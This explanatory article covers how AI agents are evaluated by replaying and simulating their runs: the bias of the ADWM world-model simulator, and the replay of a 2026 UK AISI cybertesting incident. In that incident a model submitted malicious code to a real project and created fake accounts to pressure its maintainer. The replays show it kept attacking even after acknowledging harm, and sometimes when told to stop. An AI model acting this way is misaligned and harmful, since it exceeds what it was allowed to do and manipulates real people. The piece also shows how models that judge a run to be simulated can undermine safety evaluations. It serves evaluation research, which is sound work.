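Deployment simulation replaces only one response or, for an agent, everything it does after one user message. The earlier part of the transcript is from the old model's deployment. Suppose users first ask an agent to prepare a clean-up of their files, then tell it to go ahead. During preparation, the old agent fails to make a backup in 1% of tasks and the new one in 10%. Without a backup, either agent destroys something important 20% of the time. The new agent's real harm rate is 2%, but a replay that starts from the second message uses the old agent's preparations and gives an estimate of 0.2%.

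In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. The comparison of prefixes is consistent with this result for chat. GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, but using GPT-5.2's conversations instead changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Williams and colleagues report no such comparison for agents, whose early choices can have much larger consequences.

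The simulation gets harder the longer it follows the new model, because the original run contains the right answer only for tool calls that the old model also made. If the new model opens a different file, the contents can still come from the copy of the code, but if it writes to a colleague, the simulator has to invent the reply. The simulation is therefore least reliable when the new model does something the old one never did, and those are often the actions that need examining in a safety evaluation.

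Liu and colleagues use a different kind of simulator, ADWM, which learns from logs how an environment responds. It converts each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. A diffusion model then predicts the next observation by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. The agent under evaluation chooses an action, the simulator predicts what follows, and the two alternate until the task ends. Another part of the network estimates the reward.

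Because ADWM treats the logging policy as unknown, it leaves out the propensities, and this changes what it simulates. ADWM multiplies the probability of each possible next observation o by a factor that depends on the new agent's later actions:

C(o) = E[ π(a₁ | h₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · … ]

Here a₁, a₂, … are the actions that follow in runs like those in the log, and h₁, h₂, … are the histories before them. Dividing each probability by the logging policy's, as in an importance weight, would make the average exactly 1, and the factor would drop out. It should drop out, because a website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent would do afterwards.

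Suppose a click leads to page A or page B with equal probability, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. On page A, the old and new agents both press the first button 90% of the time. On page B, the old agent presses it 90% of the time and the new agent only 10%. The factor is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for page A and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for page B. At full strength, it would make the simulator show page A 82% of the time instead of 50%. Liu and colleagues say that dropping the logging policy keeps the simulation close to the recorded data. The factor's strength is adjustable, but it makes the simulator show more situations in which the new agent behaves like the old one, so the simulation could miss harm that comes from behaving differently.

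They tested ADWM in six comparisons. In five of them, the simulator ranked five versions of a single agent by performance. The versions took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. In the sixth, it ranked ten versions based on two agents. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
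|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.48 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| IPS | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The other methods in the table failed even though the team gave them token probabilities, which ADWM does not use. Some of the self-normalised method's high scores came from rounding errors that produced ties. ADWM's results are also uncertain, because most are based on only five versions. For its lowest score, the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.

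Ranking versions that differ mainly in how randomly they act is also much easier than estimating a harm rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the ranking and that errors can build up from step to step. ADWM may help a developer choose which agents to test further, but their results don't support using it to show that an agent meets a safety limit.

### Replaying the UK incident

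Evaluators can also replay a single run to find out why an agent did something harmful. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing AI agents with internet access on a cybersecurity exercise. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

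The exercise may have included simulated people, and Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as one of them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They took the run up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as agent software does when a run becomes too long. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A language model without internet access supplied the tool results, based on the original transcripts.

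The team tried up to 16 edits to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm someone and was not allowed. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only questioned the model about the situation would have badly underestimated the danger.

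When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the replay, it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. A single response could not have shown this change. A second model reviewed the tool results and judged that they suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs.

The team could not recreate the live internet, including how the maintainer and the website would have reacted to new actions. In every experiment, they also replaced misleading wording in the original July summary, such as calling real people "personas". Their results therefore show how Mythos 5 responds to a more accurate summary, not how often the July summary would have led to an attack.

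Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, but every replay began after it had already prepared an attack, so the result doesn't mean that it always attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 original runs. Even that rate applies only to difficult cybersecurity exercises with the usual safeguards switched off.

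To test whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 invented exercises with simulated tools. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted a delivery, but newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

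The replay's own records could also be misleading. When the team could see only summaries of a model's reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts included a refusal to continue. The team believes these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. If so, counting them as the agents' refusals would greatly overstate how often the agents refused.

Simulated tools may also become less convincing as models improve. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported in April that no tested model could reliably distinguish the study's simulated runs from real deployment data. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs on the invented exercises that its tool results were fabricated, and the team left it out of their main analysis of the July incident for the same reason. If a model that believes its tool results are fabricated misbehaves, it may be because it thinks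 nobody can be hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6.1 Sol, which found such statements in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the tools were real. In July, Mythos 5 had also wrongly believed that the maintainer was simulated.
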